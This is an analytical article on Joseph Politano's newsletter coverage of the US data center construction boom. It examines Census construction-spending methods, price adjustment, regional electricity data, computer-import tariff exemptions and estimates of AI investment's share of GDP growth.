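# Joseph Politano's analyses of the US data center construction boom

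## Politano's newsletter and the Census figures he relies on

Data centers house the computers that run websites, video streaming and cloud storage. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, technology companies in the United States have been building data centers much faster as they compete to train and run AI systems. The economic analyst Joseph Politano has followed this boom since 2024, mostly through monthly federal government figures.

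Politano writes Apricitas Economics, a newsletter on the US economy. He charts official data and builds his articles around the charts. *The AI Investment Boom*, published in October 2024, uses statistics on construction, computer imports, technology companies' physical assets, employment and electricity use. The newsletter had over 45,000 subscribers then and over 72,000 by the time of his 2025 article on the subject.

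Politano's figures for data center construction come from the U.S. Census Bureau, the government's main collector of economic statistics. Readers can check them, which is a strength of his approach, but his conclusions are limited by what the Bureau leaves out or has to estimate.

### What counts as construction put in place

The U.S. Census Bureau measures the value of construction put in place, which its *Definitions of Construction* describes as the value of the work builders do on site in a given period. This includes materials, labor, the contractor's profit, architects' and engineers' fees, overhead, and the interest and taxes the owner pays during construction. It also includes systems installed in the structure, such as wiring, central air-conditioning and emergency backup power.

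The Bureau records work in the month when it happens, regardless of when the project began or when the contractor gets paid. Suppose a company announces a $1.2 billion data center building that will take two years to build. The announcement adds nothing to the series. If the work proceeds evenly, the project then adds $50 million a month for 24 months.

Work on real projects is spread less evenly. In *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, Federal Reserve economists Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) cite the Bureau's estimate that on projects of more than $100 million that take over three years, builders typically do about half the work, by value, in the first year and 90 percent by the end of the second. They also report that announced plans for data centers came to more than $1 trillion, including equipment, in the fall of 2025. But a typical plan takes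 about a year to reach the start of construction, and developers have historically abandoned about a third of plans.

### Why data centers are a kind of office

An older set of definitions in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Selected Private Nonresidential Construction Put in Place* has no entry for data centers. It lists "computer centers" under general office buildings, along with administration buildings. Politano said in an interview that this was because the Bureau had presumed data centers were "just a part of office buildings." Construction Owners' *Data Center Spending's Modest Impact* (2026) quotes the interview and credits the original report to Meghan McCarty Carino of Marketplace.

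That did little harm while data centers were few, but by 2024 the single figure combined two opposite trends. Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, described the effect in NAIOP's *Diving Deeper Into Construction Spending*. Private spending on office construction fell by only 1.7 percent between May 2023 and May 2024, but within that category, spending on general and financial offices fell by 18 percent while spending on data centers rose by 69 percent, to a third of the total.

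The Bureau began publishing separate data center figures on July 1, 2024, after years of requests from Simonson's association and others. The figures go back to 2014. Politano published his first article on the boom about three months after the release.

The Bureau's monthly press release gives only the office total, while the data center line is in the historical files for private construction. The current definitions divide offices into general, data center and financial, but they keep "computer centers" under general and include no rule for distinguishing them from data centers.

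### What the figures leave out, and what they take in besides AI

The largest omission from the Census construction figures is the computers. The Bureau's definitions exclude "racks or servers in data centers", on the same principle that excludes X-ray machines from hospital figures. Politano cautioned readers in 2024 that the construction figure covered only the physical buildings.

The omission is large. Brandsaas and colleagues put spending on data center structures at about $40 billion a year in the first half of 2025, and all data center investment, including equipment, at about $180 billion a year by the end of 2025. The total is rougher than the figure for buildings because the national accounts have no line for data center equipment. The economists simulated it from individual project plans and checked the method against how far business spending on computers had risen above its 2015–2022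 trend.

The figures also exclude land, maintenance and repairs. The Census Bureau counts power plants, substations and transmission lines in a separate power category, even when a utility builds them to serve data centers. The series Politano uses covers only private construction. The Bureau classifies projects by who owns them during construction, so a data center that a government agency builds for itself goes into the public figures.

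In another respect, the series is too broad to measure spending on AI. The Bureau classifies a building by the hardware it is meant to hold, not by what the hardware will do. Our World in Data's *Monthly spending on data center construction in the United States* (2026) points out that data centers also serve streaming and cloud storage, and the Census files don't separate those uses from AI. Our World in Data's *How much is the US spending on building data centers?* (2026) reports that monthly spending, adjusted for inflation, nearly tripled between late 2022 and January 2026. The timing suggests that AI is probably the reason for most of the increase, but companies were building data centers long before the AI boom, and some of today's spending would have happened anyway.

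### Reading an annual rate

Most of the numbers Politano and the press quote are seasonally adjusted annual rates. To calculate one, the Census Bureau takes a single month's spending, removes the usual effect of the season, and multiplies by twelve.

*Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026) reports that data center construction ran at an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026. Builders therefore did roughly $8.8 billion of work that month, one-twelfth of the annual rate. The total for the past year was well below $105.2 billion because the rate had been much lower in the preceding months.

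A month's annual rate is easy to confuse with a full-year total. In early 2026, the annual rate for December 2025 stood at $45 billion, while Richter's *Construction Spending on Data Centers, Factories, Powerplants, and Office Buildings* put total spending for 2025 at $41 billion. Both figures were correct on the data available at the time. When spending is growing, the latest annual rate is nearly always higher than the last full year's total.

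Seasonal adjustment is a smaller complication. Builders get more done in mild months than in winter, so the raw figure for a month differs from a twelfth of its seasonally adjusted annual rate. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) gives both for private offices, including data centers. The annual rate of $145.6 billion works out to $12.1 billion for the month, while the raw figure was $12.8 billion. In December 2025 the raw figure was the lower of the two, at $7.3 billion compared with $7.6 billion adjusted.

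### Could rising costs explain the boom?

The Bureau adjusts its figures for the season "but not price changes." These nominal figures can therefore rise because companies are building more or because the same building costs more. Real, or inflation-adjusted, figures remove the effect of rising prices.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the official price measure, the producer price index for nonresidential building construction. The agency prices each component of a set of model buildings, then adds the overhead and profit that contractors report. Because the models stay the same, the index tracks the price of a given building and does not reflect any shift toward larger ones.

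In an earlier article of the same name, Richter compared this index with the Census series. From the start of 2023 to August 2025, the index rose by 1.0 percent and spending on data centers rose by 219 percent. Adjusted for the price increase, real spending grew by about 216 percent, so the adjustment makes little difference over this period.

Adjusting for prices matters more for comparisons that begin earlier, because construction prices rose by 37 percent in 2021 and 2022. Spending on data centers grew nearly fivefold between the beginning of 2021 and August 2025, or roughly three and a half times after the adjustment.

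Prices have started to climb again. Wolf Street's *Construction Spending on Data Centers, Factories, Chip Plants, Powerplants, Office Buildings* (2026) shows that the index rose 3.3 percent in the year to March 2026 while data center spending rose 34 percent, so real spending grew by about 30 percent. *Construction spending sinks overall* (2026), from the accounting firm KPMG, gives a higher figure, with input prices for new construction up 7.2 percent in a year. That figure measures what builders pay for supplies such as diesel, excluding labor, rather than what they charge for a finished building. Even if builders passed on the whole increase, it would account for little of the 93.9 percent rise in data center spending in the year to October 2026.

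One weakness of this test is that the index covers nonresidential buildings in general. Data centers need a lot of electrical equipment, and Construction Owners reported shortages of electrical components and tariffs that had pushed up the price of copper, steel and aluminum, so data center costs may well have risen faster than average. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP, has no dedicated price index for data centers either, and since 2025 has used an equal blend of the indexes for new industrial buildings and new warehouses. Our World in Data follows the same approach. Even so, costs could explain the growth since 2023 only if the price of a data center had more than tripled by August 2025 while prices for nonresidential buildings as a whole barely moved.

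### How firm the monthly estimates are

The Census figures come from a voluntary survey with a low response rate. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Construction Spending* methodology, the Bureau draws its sample from lists of projects compiled by Dodge, a private company. It selects every private nonresidential project worth $100 million or more, half of those between $10 million and $100 million, and smaller fractions below that. Each month it asks the owners how much work took place.

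Large data centers are thus almost certain to be in the sample, and the sampling error is small, about 1 percent for private offices as a whole in September 2026. But that margin covers only the error from chance in which projects were selected. In 2025 the response rate for private nonresidential projects was 17.9 percent, and the Bureau imputed (estimated) 77.8 percent of the amounts.

When a project doesn't report its spending for a month, the Bureau looks at projects that did report, with similar costs and a similar number of months since work began. It applies the share of total cost they spent that month to the missing project. The groups it describes are based on cost and age, not building type. If data centers go up faster than other projects of the same cost, this method would spread their spending over too long a period. The methodology gives no separate response rate for data centers,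 so it is hard to tell how much this matters.

The Bureau then raises its estimates for private nonresidential projects by 25 percent to account for those missing from Dodge's lists. Dodge is probably less likely to miss a large data center than a small shop, so the increase may somewhat overstate the level of data center construction. A constant percentage does not affect growth rates, which Politano mostly uses when he describes a boom.

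The Census Bureau's figure for the newest month is always preliminary, and the Bureau revises it over the next two months as late reports arrive. These changes are usually minor, and the first revision changes total private construction by 0.75 percent on average. Each July, the Bureau also revises several years of data at once. Engineering Inc.'s *New Data Signals Shift from Manufacturing to Digital Infrastructure* (2026) describes the July 2026 revision, which covered the raw data back to January 2024 and the seasonally adjusted data back to January 2019.

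The annual revision can be large. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, December 2025* (2026), released in February 2026, put private office construction for September 2025 at an annual rate of $90.0 billion. By its November 2026 release, the Bureau had raised that figure to $104.4 billion, an increase of 16 percent. The office category includes data centers, so articles written before and after July 2026 can give quite different numbers for the same month of 2025 without either writer having made a mistake.

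## 2023 to 2024: who was building data centers, and where

In October 2024, Politano reported in Apricitas that spending on data center construction had reached an annual rate of $28.6 billion, up 57 percent in a year and 114 percent in two. He noted that Americans were spending about the same amount on building restaurants, bars and retail stores combined.

His percentages imply a rate of about $13.4 billion two years earlier and $18.2 billion one year earlier, so spending growth sped up from 36 percent in the first year to 57 percent in the second. In his column for NAIOP, Simonson counted twelve monthly increases in a row up to May 2024.

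In *Rising demand fuels surge in US data centre construction*, Tillett (2024) found that spending had grown by more than 250 percent since the first quarter of 2021, which implies a rate of around $8 billion or less in that quarter. Spending had therefore already risen by roughly two-thirds by the late summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Tillett, an economist at the consultancy Oxford Economics, attributes the growth to cloud computing and remote work as well as AI.

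Politano could not have followed this rise in the Census figures as it happened, because the Bureau didn't publish separate figures for data centers until July 2024. His main article on the tech industry in 2023, Apricitas' *What was the Tech-cession?*, is about layoffs and doesn't discuss data center construction. He noticed that technology executives had begun "excitedly talking up their AI investments" instead of their job cuts, but he didn't have the data to show what they were buying until a year later.

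### The companies paying for it

Politano attributes most of the spending to computing infrastructure providers such as Amazon, web search firms such as Google, and software publishers such as Microsoft. In the year before his article, information technology companies added more than $95 billion to their net holdings of property, plant and equipment, a record at the time.

That is over three times the construction figure, largely because it includes the computers. The companies' purchases were larger still, because the figure is net and excludes spending to replace equipment that was wearing out. But it also includes offices and other property unrelated to AI, which Politano didn't try to separate out.

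Adjusted for inflation, US businesses' investment in computers and related equipment rose 16.6 percent in a year, after being nearly flat for most of the 2010s. Companies bought more when their staff began working from home during the pandemic, cut back a little in 2022, and began buying heavily again in late 2023.

Software publishers' real investment in equipment grew 96 percent from 2021 to 2023, while their investment in intellectual property, which includes AI models and the research behind them, grew 40 percent. Data processing and web search companies still invested more in total, but software publishers were catching up fastest. These detailed figures cover only about a year after ChatGPT's release, so some of the growth in equipment investment may have had little to do with the AI race.

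Politano shows how much the industry had changed by comparing Meta's spending in 2024 with two purchases it made when it was called Facebook. By his figures, the company paid $1.2 billion for Instagram, which had 13 employees, and $15 billion two years later for WhatsApp, which had 55. Neither owned much beyond office space and programmers' workstations. In the first half of 2024 alone, Meta's capital expenditure was $15.2 billion, about what it had paid for WhatsApp. Much of that went to computing for its Llama AI models.

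The comparison mixes acquisitions with capital expenditure. The money spent on Instagram and WhatsApp went to their owners, while capital expenditure pays for new buildings and machines. The comparison still supports Politano's point that a successful internet company once needed little equipment.

Politano also claims that the AI boom has been "more hardware-intensive than any tech boom in history," but his evidence supports only a contrast with the 2010s, when software companies grew quickly while owning few physical assets. He gives no comparable figures for the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies spent heavily on cables and network equipment. He also doesn't define "hardware-intensive," and whether the claim is true could depend on whether hardware is measured against revenue or against the number of workers.

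### Few new jobs in tech

Relative to the number of workers, the change was certainly large, because technology companies were hardly hiring. Politano found that the US had added only 32,000 tech jobs in a year, a slower pace than at any point in 2021, 2022 or the nine years before the pandemic. Software publishers and computing infrastructure companies, which were leading the boom, had added almost none. Revenue had grown by 12 to 15 percent across software, web search and computing infrastructure, so weak revenue didn't explain the slow hiring.

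Politano connects the weak hiring to what he calls the "tech-cession" of 2022 and 2023. In his 2023 article, he described companies that hired at an unprecedented pace after COVID hit and then stopped, leaving the industry with half a million more workers than before the pandemic. He does not argue in the October 2024 article that AI was replacing programmers, and his figures are not enough to determine whether it was.

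Data center employment rose from 306,000 workers in 2016 to 501,000 in 2023, according to the Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025). The standstill Politano found in computing infrastructure employment was therefore a change from recent years.

His estimate that tech gained 32,000 jobs may even have been too high. Fortune (2025) reported that a preliminary government revision had cut employment in the information industry by 67,000, or 2.3 percent. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the information industry also includes broadcasting and the revision mostly concerns the year to March 2025, which overlaps with the period Politano studied by about six months. But the revision was about twice the size of the gain he reported, which makes tech hiring look weaker than he thought.

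Politano found more benefit for workers in other industries. Total compensation in semiconductor manufacturing rose 25 percent between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024. He attributes this gain in pay to the soaring value of stock options at companies such as the chip designer NVIDIA, and it is little evidence of how many people chipmakers hired.

Politano reports that commercial construction added about 30,000 jobs in a year, nearly as many as the whole tech sector added. He attributes only "some" of them to data centers. He also mentions hiring to build chip factories and power infrastructure, but doesn't estimate how much of it is due to AI.

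Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) put the worker shortage across all types of construction at almost 350,000. It also reported too few specialists in cooling and electrical work, the two trades that data centers need most.

### Which regions were growing

The Census Bureau publishes data center spending for four large regions but not for states. For 2023, it reported $8.5 billion of construction in the South (42 percent of the total), $6.1 billion in the West, $5.0 billion in the Midwest and $0.4 billion in the Northeast (2 percent).

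In 2024, Politano wrote that the boom remained strongest in its traditional Southern clusters but was growing much faster in the Midwest and on the West Coast, while the Northeast was "functionally unaffected." However, the Census West region includes the Mountain states, such as Arizona and Utah, as well as the West Coast, so its growth may not have come from California, Oregon or Washington.

The evidence for the Midwest is stronger. Construction Dive, using data from Dodge, reported that four of the five most expensive data centers to break ground in 2023 were there, and that Meta and Amazon were among the companies building them. Census Bureau figures for all private office construction, which include data centers, rose 16 percent in the Midwest and 12 percent in the South in 2024, but fell 14 percent in the West. The West could still have had a data center boom, because ordinary office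 building was shrinking, but these figures aren't evidence of one.

Politano explains that companies cluster data centers because grouping them makes them cheaper to run and cuts delays in sending data between them, though companies still have to spread them out somewhat to reach users and avoid overloading local infrastructure. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster. Virginia has a dense fiber network and access to four undersea cables, according to *Commercial electricity demand grew fastest in states with rapid computing facility growth* (2024) from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal government's energy statistics agency.

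### Using electricity to compare states

Politano used the EIA's figures for commercial electricity use in each state to look within regions. The commercial category includes data centers, along with offices, shops, hospitals, schools and warehouses. If commercial use rises sharply in a state with many data centers but barely changes elsewhere, data centers are the likely reason.

Politano gave figures for three states in October 2024. He updated them and added Oregon a year later in Apricitas' *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*, an article mainly about computer imports. The table shows his numbers beside the EIA's for 2019 to 2023. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

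| State | EIA: growth, 2019–2023 | Apricitas, October 2024: growth since 2019 | Apricitas, 2025: growth since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 14 TWh | 30% | 45% (24 TWh) |
| Texas | 13 TWh | 10% | more than 16% (21 TWh) |
| Oregon | not given | not given | 47% (8 TWh) |
| North Dakota | 37% (2.6 TWh) | more than 45% (no base year stated) | 65% (4.6 TWh) |

In 2024 Politano wrote that North Dakota's commercial electricity use had risen by more than 45 percent "after the opening of several key data centers in 2022", which could mean growth since 2022 or since some earlier year. The EIA's numbers and his 2025 numbers both imply that the state used about 7 TWh in 2019, so his later figure of 65 percent measures growth since 2019. The 45 percent falls between the EIA's 37 percent for 2023 and his 65 percent, which is consistent with his having counted from 2019 in the earlier analysis too.

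Percentages can mislead. North Dakota's electricity use grew fastest in percentage terms, but the state added less than a fifth as much as Virginia. Texas added nearly as much as Virginia, but its percentage growth looks modest because it already used so much electricity.

In his 2024 article, Politano described commercial customers as a smaller source of growth in US electricity demand than homes and factories. However, the EIA was predicting that commercial demand would rise 3 percent that year, after growing only 5 percent in total between 2007 and 2023. In his 2025 article, Politano reported that commercial electricity sales had grown about 7 percent since 2020 and had become the largest contributor to growth in US electricity use.

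### How well electricity tracks data centers

Virginia is the best case for Politano's method. Utilities there connected 94 new data centers between 2019 and the EIA's 2024 analysis. Goldman Sachs found that commercial power use in Virginia rose 37 percent from 2016 to 2023, while use by the state's other sectors and in other states was roughly flat.

The bank's analysts then compared Virginia with a statistical "doppelganger", a stand-in for the state without its data center boom, and estimated that data centers had raised electricity demand in 2023 by 2.2 gigawatts. If that is an average over the year, it comes to about 19 TWh, roughly the entire increase in the state's commercial electricity use since 2016.

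In Texas the same inference is much weaker. The EIA attributes the state's growth to cryptocurrency mining as well as data centers, and Facilities Dive notes that the commercial category includes bitcoin miners. Politano acknowledged that Texas had tried to attract both, but his figures don't separate their shares of the growth. Texas is also large, with many other businesses that use power. For North Dakota, the EIA attributes the growth to "large computing facilities", a term that doesn't specify what the computers were used for.

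Data centers still account for a small share of commercial electricity use nationally. *Which States Are Seeing the Fastest Growth*, an analysis of EIA data by the software company Journyx, cites the agency's estimate that servers used 7 percent of commercial electricity in 2025, not counting their cooling. Changes in other commercial use can easily hide a data center boom. Between 2019 and 2023, commercial use grew by 42 TWh in the ten states with the largest increases and fell by 28 TWh in the other forty. Any of those forty states could have opened several data centers and still shown a decline.

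They can also create the appearance of a boom. In the first four months of 2026, Journyx found, commercial sales grew fastest in Nebraska, Ohio, Indiana and Arizona, followed by Rhode Island at 14.4 percent. Rhode Island is in the region with the least data center construction, so weather or some other cause more likely explains its growth.

Electricity sales also lag construction. A data center uses little power until it opens, so the growth Politano measured in 2024 came mostly from facilities that companies had started building some years earlier. Sales can therefore miss a state where construction is just beginning. In Illinois, commercial electricity sales fell 7.9 percent between 2015 and 2025, yet the *Data Center Report* from ConstructConnect, a company that tracks building projects, lists the state as one of four that each had more than $10 billion of data center construction starts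 in 2026. The EIA's sales data also exclude power that a data center generates for itself, since they cover only what utilities and other suppliers deliver.

### Virginia and Texas since 2024

Later electricity data support Politano's emphasis on Texas and Virginia. The EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026) reports that Virginia's commercial sales grew by nearly 30 TWh between 2019 and 2025, more than in any other state except Texas. That is an increase of about 56 percent from the 2019 level implied by Politano's figures. The agency calls data centers the main cause but also mentions electric vehicles and the switch to electricity in buildings. Journyx calculates that Texas and Virginia accounted for 44.6 percent of the total growth among states where commercial sales rose between 2015 and 2025.

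Construction has spread more widely. According to Dodge Construction Network, most data center projects in planning as of July 2024 were still in Texas and Virginia. But ConstructConnect reported that Louisiana led in the first ten months of 2025, with $12.5 billion of new projects, followed by Virginia at $7.4 billion, Mississippi at $6.0 billion and Texas at $5.7 billion. In 2026 the four states above $10 billion were North Carolina, Indiana, Illinois and Michigan, with Virginia and Texas close behind.

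A single huge project can put a state at the top of the list, because these figures count a project's full value when work begins. Even so, the leading states changed almost completely in a year. Route Fifty's *Data center growth goes full steam ahead across the US* (2026) describes a market report that found 64 percent of construction in places where data centers had been less common. The report lists Texas, Tennessee, Wisconsin and Ohio among these newer markets and forecasts that Texas will overtake Virginia.

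Virginia and Texas still had a much larger share of the country's data center sites than of its population. Axios' *America's data center growth hot spots, mapped* (2025) counted 663 operating data centers in Virginia and 405 in Texas, together about a quarter of the national total. The two states also had more than a third of the nearly 3,000 data centers that companies were building or planning. These counts don't account for size, so a small server building counts the same as an enormous AI campus.

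Politano's regional pattern has held up in part. Another issue of ConstructConnect's *Data Center Report* puts 71 percent of the spending planned through the end of 2026 in the South and 20.2 percent in the Midwest, with almost nothing in the Northeast. The West has 8.7 percent, compared with 31 percent of actual construction in 2023. Plans and completed work are different measures, and developers may drop some projects, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the fast growth Politano saw in the West did not last.

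Politano had better support for his 2024 claim that AI companies increasingly wanted to build near large supplies of electricity. He pointed to Microsoft's deal to reopen a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. ConstructConnect says the search for power and water is one reason construction moved toward the South and Midwest. In Texas, according to Route Fifty, requests for new projects poured in after a 2023 law required officials to consider them when forecasting demand. By March 2026, Journyx reports, the state's main grid operator was tracking requests from large users to connect about 410 gigawatts of demand, 87 percent of it for data centers, though many of these projects may never be built.

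## 2025: tariff-free computers and the boom's share of economic growth

President Trump raised tariffs sharply in 2025 but exempted computers and many computer parts from most of the new ones. In *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*, published in Apricitas on October 5, 2025, Politano argued that AI companies had become completely reliant on this exemption. The exemption covered $34 billion of imports a month, more than any other in the trade war.

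### The computers cost far more than the buildings

By then, spending on data center construction exceeded $41 billion a year, more than triple the rate three years earlier. Real investment in computers and related equipment had risen by almost $100 billion in a year to nearly $250 billion, about six times the spending on construction.

The $250 billion also includes computers for ordinary offices, and Politano adjusted it for inflation but did not adjust the construction figure. Still, even by Brandsaas and colleagues' lower estimate, the equipment costs several times as much as the buildings.

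US companies buy most of this equipment abroad. Politano found that imports of the large computers used in data centers exceeded $235 billion a year, up 227 percent since before ChatGPT's release, while imports of computer parts had more than doubled to over $67 billion. Taiwan was the largest supplier, and its sales to the US had risen from about $25 billion a year in late 2023 to $160 billion. Most of those sales were complete systems ready to slot into server racks, usually with GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculations for AI, already installed.

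Imports from Mexico more than tripled in two years. Only China's computer sales to the US fell in 2025, because the 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods had no exemption for electronics.

The US imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao's *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (2026). That is a pace of about $286 billion a year, about a fifth above Politano's 2025 figure for large computers if the two categories match.

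These figures measure dollar value rather than the number of machines. The number of processing units arriving from Mexico fell by 9 percent between 2019 and 2025 while their average value rose three and a half times, according to *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for technology companies.

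### How the exemption favors data centers

Politano argues that exempting computers from tariffs shifts some investment from factories to AI. A company that builds a data center can import its computers tariff-free, while a company that builds an aircraft factory pays tariffs on imported machinery. The exemption therefore makes data centers cheaper relative to factories, though it doesn't make computers cheaper than they were before the trade war.

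As evidence, he points out that real investment in structures had fallen since the start of 2025 and investment in industrial equipment had grown only slowly, while investment in electronics was booming. Later figures show the same split. A Minneapolis Fed study found that imports of AI-related products had grown 73 percent since 2023, compared with 3 percent for all other imports (Fortune, 2026). In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) calculated that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

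But strong demand for AI could produce this pattern even if the exemption had no effect. Data center construction was already growing fast in 2023 and 2024, before the tariffs. Furman also attributes some of the weakness elsewhere to the boom itself, which adds to demand in an economy near full employment, pushing up interest rates and discouraging investment in areas such as housing. Tariffs that raise costs for factories but not data centers should shift some investment toward data centers, but Politano doesn't estimate how much.

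Politano also argues that the administration's policy encouraged companies to build data centers while making it harder to power them. Data centers need a lot of electricity, but the administration did not exempt power equipment from tariffs. Power companies were paying substantial tariffs on transformers, batteries and switches, and 50 percent on copper wiring. The administration was also trying to cancel clean energy projects, and had stalled the nearly complete Revolution Wind project in Rhode Island.

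Politano says this is partly why electricity prices had risen more than 6 percent in a year. He presents the tariffs as worsening an existing shortage and does not try to separate their effect from that of rising demand.

Politano concludes that the White House was making "a giant gamble" on AI. The US will have the leading software and the infrastructure that runs it if AI brings about the next economic revolution, but otherwise it will be left with "a bunch of distressed assets" and will have invested too little in more useful projects. He wants the government to exempt other industries from tariffs too, rather than tax computers.

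The government's share of this gamble depends on how many data centers would exist without the exemption. If technology companies would have built most of them anyway, the gamble is mainly theirs, and the policy only makes it larger.

### Would ordinary tariffs have stopped the boom?

Politano wrote that the boom "would simply be impossible" if technology companies paid the same tariffs as carmakers or homebuilders. The journalist Derek Thompson quoted the line in *Trump's AI Policy Is Indefensible*.

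Politano's own figures for the tariffs avoided suggest otherwise. He estimated that importers would have paid an extra $8.9 billion so far in 2025 at the 10 percent baseline rate in place since April, or $19.2 billion at the country-specific rates. The first figure implies about $89 billion of imports. On that amount, the second implies an average rate of about 21.6 percent.

Those sums cover only part of a year. At the annual rates in his article, imports of large computers and parts came to about $302 billion. The Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that large technology companies' capital expenditure exceeded $275 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. At that pace, the companies would have spent about $367 billion over the year. They include hyperscalers, which run computing facilities on the largest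 scale, and a few others such as Tesla and IBM.

| Tariff rate | Cost on $302 billion of imports | Share of $367 billion capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (baseline) | $30 billion | 8% |
| 21.6% (average of country rates) | $65 billion | 18% |
| 50% (rate on copper wiring) | $151 billion | 41% |

This calculation assumes that companies would import just as much despite the tariffs, that foreign suppliers would not cut their prices, and that the large technology companies would pay all of the tariffs. Other businesses import computers too, so the technology companies would pay only part of the total. But their capital expenditure is worldwide, and the tariffs would be a larger share of what they spend in the US.

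The table also applies tariffs to every computer from Mexico. But SemiAnalysis explains that goods that met the rules of the US trade agreement with Mexico and Canada were exempt anyway. This could matter a lot, because Carpinelli and colleagues found that servers came largely from Mexico and Vietnam.

Tariffs costing $65 billion might not have stopped the boom. The same companies' spending rose by about $120 billion in a year, from $245 billion in 2024, and that increase was nearly twice what the tariffs would have cost.

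Estimates for a single server rack also suggest that the investment would remain worthwhile under a tariff. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a modern AI rack costs about $4.5 million to deploy, including its share of the building and power systems, with the rack itself accounting for about two-thirds of that. A 21.6 percent tariff on the rack would add about $650,000. Cloud companies charge at least $6.6 million a year to rent out an equivalent rack, which costs about $0.2 million a year to run. At that price, the tariff would lengthen the time needed to recover the investment from about eight and a half months to just under ten. This assumes that customers rent the rack all year at the advertised price, and large customers often negotiate their own contracts. But profits would have to be far lower for the tariff to make the investment not worthwhile.

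CCIA doesn't predict an end to the boom either, though it has a strong incentive to stress the damage. It calculates that a 25 percent tariff on semiconductors and servers would act as a 15.6 percent tax on data center construction and put about $900 billion of planned investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. That is $180 billion a year, about a fifth of the $840 billion that Furman says the US already spends annually on data centers and the computers and communications equipment in them.

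The fall in imports from China shows that tariffs can change where companies buy their computers. But buyers could turn to Taiwan or Mexico, so the fall isn't evidence of what would happen if every supplier faced tariffs.

Politano's word "impossible" is therefore too strong for tariffs at the country rates he used, which would probably have made the boom smaller and slower. His claim is more plausible at 50 percent, the rate on some metal products that manufacturers and builders use. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that favors free trade, cited his article and agreed that AI equipment was entering the country almost tariff-free, but said free trade was not the only cause of the boom.

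### Why imported computers add little to GDP

Politano also argued that economic growth increasingly depended on AI. Investment in computers and software contributed about 0.71 percentage points of the 3.8 percent annualized growth in the second quarter of 2025, or nearly a fifth. He thought this figure was "almost certainly an underestimate" because official data don't fully capture investment in electronic parts.

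However, an investment figure like this doesn't show how much of the equipment was imported. GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding up spending by consumers, businesses, governments and foreign buyers, then subtracting what they spent on imports.

Suppose a company builds a data center, spending $80 million on servers from Taiwan and $20 million on construction by US builders. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $80 million, so GDP rises by $20 million. Subtracting imports only cancels the $80 million already counted in investment, so the servers don't shrink the US economy.

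If the company spends the same amount the next year, the project again accounts for $20 million of GDP but adds nothing to growth. A boom can therefore be large and still contribute little to growth once spending levels off.

### Estimates of the boom's contribution

Early estimates that ignored imports made the boom appear to account for almost all US growth. Furman calculated in 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 percent of GDP but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of the year. Fortune (2025) reported that he did not think growth would have stopped without the boom, because lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries.

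Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports from the same broad category of investment. This reduced its contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put the average at around 20 percent of growth over the nine months, although their rounded quarterly figures give about 15 percent. Consumer spending contributed much more, adding 1.7 points in the second quarter and 2.4 in the third.

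Their figure of 0.6 points for the second quarter is close to Politano's 0.71, but it covers more kinds of equipment and leaves out imports. His covers only investment in computers and software.

They do give some support to his view that the official figures are too low. Statisticians may mistake AI servers for ordinary business supplies, which don't count as investment. If a misclassified server is imported, GDP comes out too low because the calculation subtracts the import without having counted the purchase. The figures may also miss some of the income that US chip designers earn from hardware made abroad.

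Carpinelli and colleagues also measured the output of technology industries, rather than companies' investment. Output includes services from data centers that are already open. By this measure, technology contributed 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points to growth in the first two quarters of 2025, or about 40 percent of growth. But the measure covers much of the information technology sector, including work unrelated to AI.

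The research group Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI infrastructure equaled about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026 (Juniewicz 2026, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*). This counts data center construction, networking equipment, and spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend. The estimate measures the boom's size rather than its contribution to growth, and it includes imported equipment, so it does not mean that AI made GDP 0.8 percent larger.

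Furman's estimate from November 2026 comes closest to answering that question. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to compare what happened with a simulation in which data center spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending exceeded that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumed 75 percent of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP for US producers. After using the model to account for effects on the rest of the economy, he estimated that the extra spending raised GDP by about 0.3 percent as well.

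That is the total effect since mid-2024, not the effect on one year's growth. It rises to about 0.6 percent when Furman includes the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and encourages them to spend more. He leaves out any productivity gains from AI. He also says the true import share could be higher than 75 percent, which would make the effect smaller.

AI's contribution can be larger in a single quarter. Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI-related spending accounted for 0.73 points of the 2.1 percent annualized growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Their estimate included software and power infrastructure as well as data centers and computers. The contribution would have been larger without imports, because net imports of computers and parts alone subtracted 0.45 points.

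Politano was right that AI had become an important source of growth, and his estimate of nearly a fifth was far more cautious than the 92 percent in circulation at the time. But the investment figures he used measure US companies' spending better than the country's production.

### The exemption since 2025

Politano warned that the government had always described the exemption as temporary. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April 2025 that tariffs on electronics would come "in a month or two", and in August Trump said he would sign them within two weeks, but both missed those deadlines.

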